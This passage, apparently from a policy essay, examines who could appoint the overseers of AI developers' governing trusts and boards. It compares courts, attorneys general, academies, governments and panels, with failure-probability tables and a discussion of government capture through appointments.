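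On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president may dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). LeBlanc is therefore unlikely to return. Felten's time on the board would have ended by January 2026 anyway.

The board apparently still lacks a quorum. In mid-November 2026, Williams was the only member to appear in the recent news on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page. The staff still publish reports under rules the board adopted in October 2024, while it had a quorum. After the dismissals, Williams insisted that the board was "open for business", according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*.

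In April 2026, a staff report from a surveillance oversight board supported a contested surveillance programme. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of such programmes, said "no one should fall for it" because the board's only remaining member was a former Trump appointee. The staff's analysis may be sound, but the board has no independent majority to vouch for it. A depleted board can therefore still endorse decisions that a full board might have questioned.

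The Privacy Board's troubles had more to do with removal than with appointment. Trump had nominated both LeBlanc and Felten in 2018, but his administration still dismissed them in 2025. The Carlsberg rules require a member to step down early only on listed grounds, such as bankruptcy, long illness or unsuitability for the role. Unsuitability is vague enough to be abused, but removing a member on that ground at least requires a reason.

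### How many appointers have to fail?

Having an outside body appoint the members shifts the risk of failure from the board to that body. Outsiders appointed the Bishop Estate's trustees, but a governor could pick those outsiders. Having seven seats did not protect the Appellate Body, because the same government could block appointments to all of them.

The number of appointers therefore matters, and so does whether they must agree. Suppose five institutions each have an independent 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to act at any given time. They could fill a five-seat board in several ways.

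| Arrangement | Chance that most seats have no working appointer |
|---|---|
| One institution fills every seat | 10% |
| All five must agree on each member | 41% |
| The five choose each member by majority | 0.9% |
| Each institution fills one seat | 0.9% |

Requiring all five institutions to agree on appointments is worse than relying on a single institution, because any of the five can block them. If each institution fills its own seat, there is a 41% chance that at least one seat has no functioning institution to fill it, but the other members can usually carry on. Letting a majority of the institutions choose the members avoids that problem, but it lets three institutions control the whole board.

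Real institutions do not fail independently. A government could pressure several at once, or they could all depend on the same donor. A panel therefore helps less than these figures suggest unless its institutions have different sources of money and power.

### Who could appoint an AI developer's overseers?

| Candidate | AI expertise | Independence from the company | Exposure to political pressure | Willingness |
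|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Low, but they can use a screening committee | High | Depends on who appoints the judges | Doubtful |
| State attorneys general | Low | Fairly high | High | Plausible |
| Scientific academies | High for technical seats | Mixed | Moderate | Untested |
| National governments | Uneven | Mixed | Very high | Likely |
| A panel of institutions | Broad | High, if none takes the company's money | Lower, if they have different funders | Hard to arrange |

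These ratings are judgements, based partly on the cases above.

**Courts** could appoint the members as Hawaii's does now, with a committee finding candidates and a judge making the final choice. But the Hawaiian court was already supervising a charitable trust whose own method of appointment had broken down. A judge may be reluctant to choose overseers for a developer whose lawsuits come before the same court. Hawaii's justices stopped appointing trustees partly because doing so was damaging public trust in the judiciary. A court seems better suited to appointing members as a last resort than to doing so regularly.

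**Attorneys general** know charity law and already enforce the conditions that OpenAI accepted in 2025. If they also appointed overseers, they would have to judge the performance of people they had chosen. Many hope for higher office, as Pennsylvania's did during the Hershey dispute, and a seat overseeing a leading AI developer would be a valuable reward for a supporter. They are probably more useful as enforcers with no allies on the board to protect.

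**Scientific academies** could best fill the gap in AI safety expertise on Anthropic's Trust. Their members can judge technical work, and the Carlsberg elections show that an academy can fill seats on time for decades. But an academy would have to bar researchers with ties to developers from voting as well as from serving. Most academies were also set up to recognise scientific achievement, which doesn't show whether someone is willing to confront a chief executive.

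**National governments** employ some specialists in testing AI models, and many would probably like the power to appoint members. But no single government represents humanity, and governments are poorly placed to choose impartially because the same government may regulate the developer, buy from it and compete with it for staff.

**A panel** can combine these strengths. For example, an academy could name an AI safety researcher, and a court could name a former judge. A panel is also the hardest arrangement to set up, because each institution has to agree to take part and to keep doing so for decades. Hawaii's court decided in 2025 that members of its screening committee should serve for their personal qualities and not as delegates of groups. The same rule would suit a panel, since delegates may feel obliged to defend their own institution's interests.

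The main AI bills before the US Congress in December 2026 and Britain's proposed international compact cover matters such as testing, disclosure and human control of AI. They apparently do not address who appoints developers' overseers.

### Could a government take control this way?

The most serious objection to outside appointment is that it could give a government control of a powerful AI developer. Whoever controlled three of the five seats on Anthropic's Trust, or a majority on the OpenAI Foundation's board, could choose most of the developer's directors and, through them, its chief executive. A president who controlled those appointments could put allies in charge of some of the world's most capable AI systems without buying a share or asking Congress for a new law.

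Such a takeover might also be hard to resist, because each step could be legal. Anthropic's founders might still override the trustees, but OpenAI's investors have no comparable power over the Foundation.

Long terms slow a takeover but don't prevent it. The table is based on a president who serves for four years, names every member of a five-seat board and cannot dismiss any of them, and on members who all serve their full terms.

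| Members' terms | Seats the president fills in four years |
|---|---|
| One year | All five |
| Five years, with one ending each year | Four |
| Ten years, with one ending every two years | Two |

Ten-year terms look safe only if we assume that few members leave early. If members left at the same rate as those of Anthropic's Trust, about 80% of the members in office at the start of a presidency would leave before it ended, and the president would fill most of their seats.

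A better safeguard is to cap the number of seats any one institution can fill. An appointer limited to two of five seats can never appoint a majority. The founding documents should also bar an institution from removing the members it appoints. The *Slaughter* ruling concerns federal officials, so it would not let a president dismiss a private trustee. But if a federal agency named the trustees, a president could replace the head of the agency and so control its future appointments.

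The Federal Reserve may be an exception. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court also ruled that the administration had not given a Fed governor, whom Trump had dismissed for cause, a chance to argue her case. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow, so it would be risky to design an appointing body on the assumption that courts will treat that body like a central bank.

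Supporters of outside appointment can also reply that a government determined to control a developer has other means, such as new laws or pressure over contracts. It does, but a new law needs votes and usually attracts public attention, while the appointment of a trustee may attract very little. The existence of other means is therefore a poor reason to add one that the public is less likely to notice.

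A stronger reply is that self-selection doesn't keep governments out either. Officials can pressure sitting members or hire them away, and a board already short of members is easier to influence. A self-selecting board made up of the government's friends would keep choosing more of them. If two institutions outside the government's control each filled one seat, they could restore some of the board's independence.

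The objection therefore rules out letting a government, or an institution it can easily control, name a majority of overseers. It is much weaker against reserving a few seats for outside appointment, or against an outsider who acts only when the board has missed a deadline. Using institutions from several countries would reduce the danger further and suit a mandate that covers all of humanity. But a government that regards its leading AI developer as a matter of national security may not accept foreigners choosing that developer's overseers.
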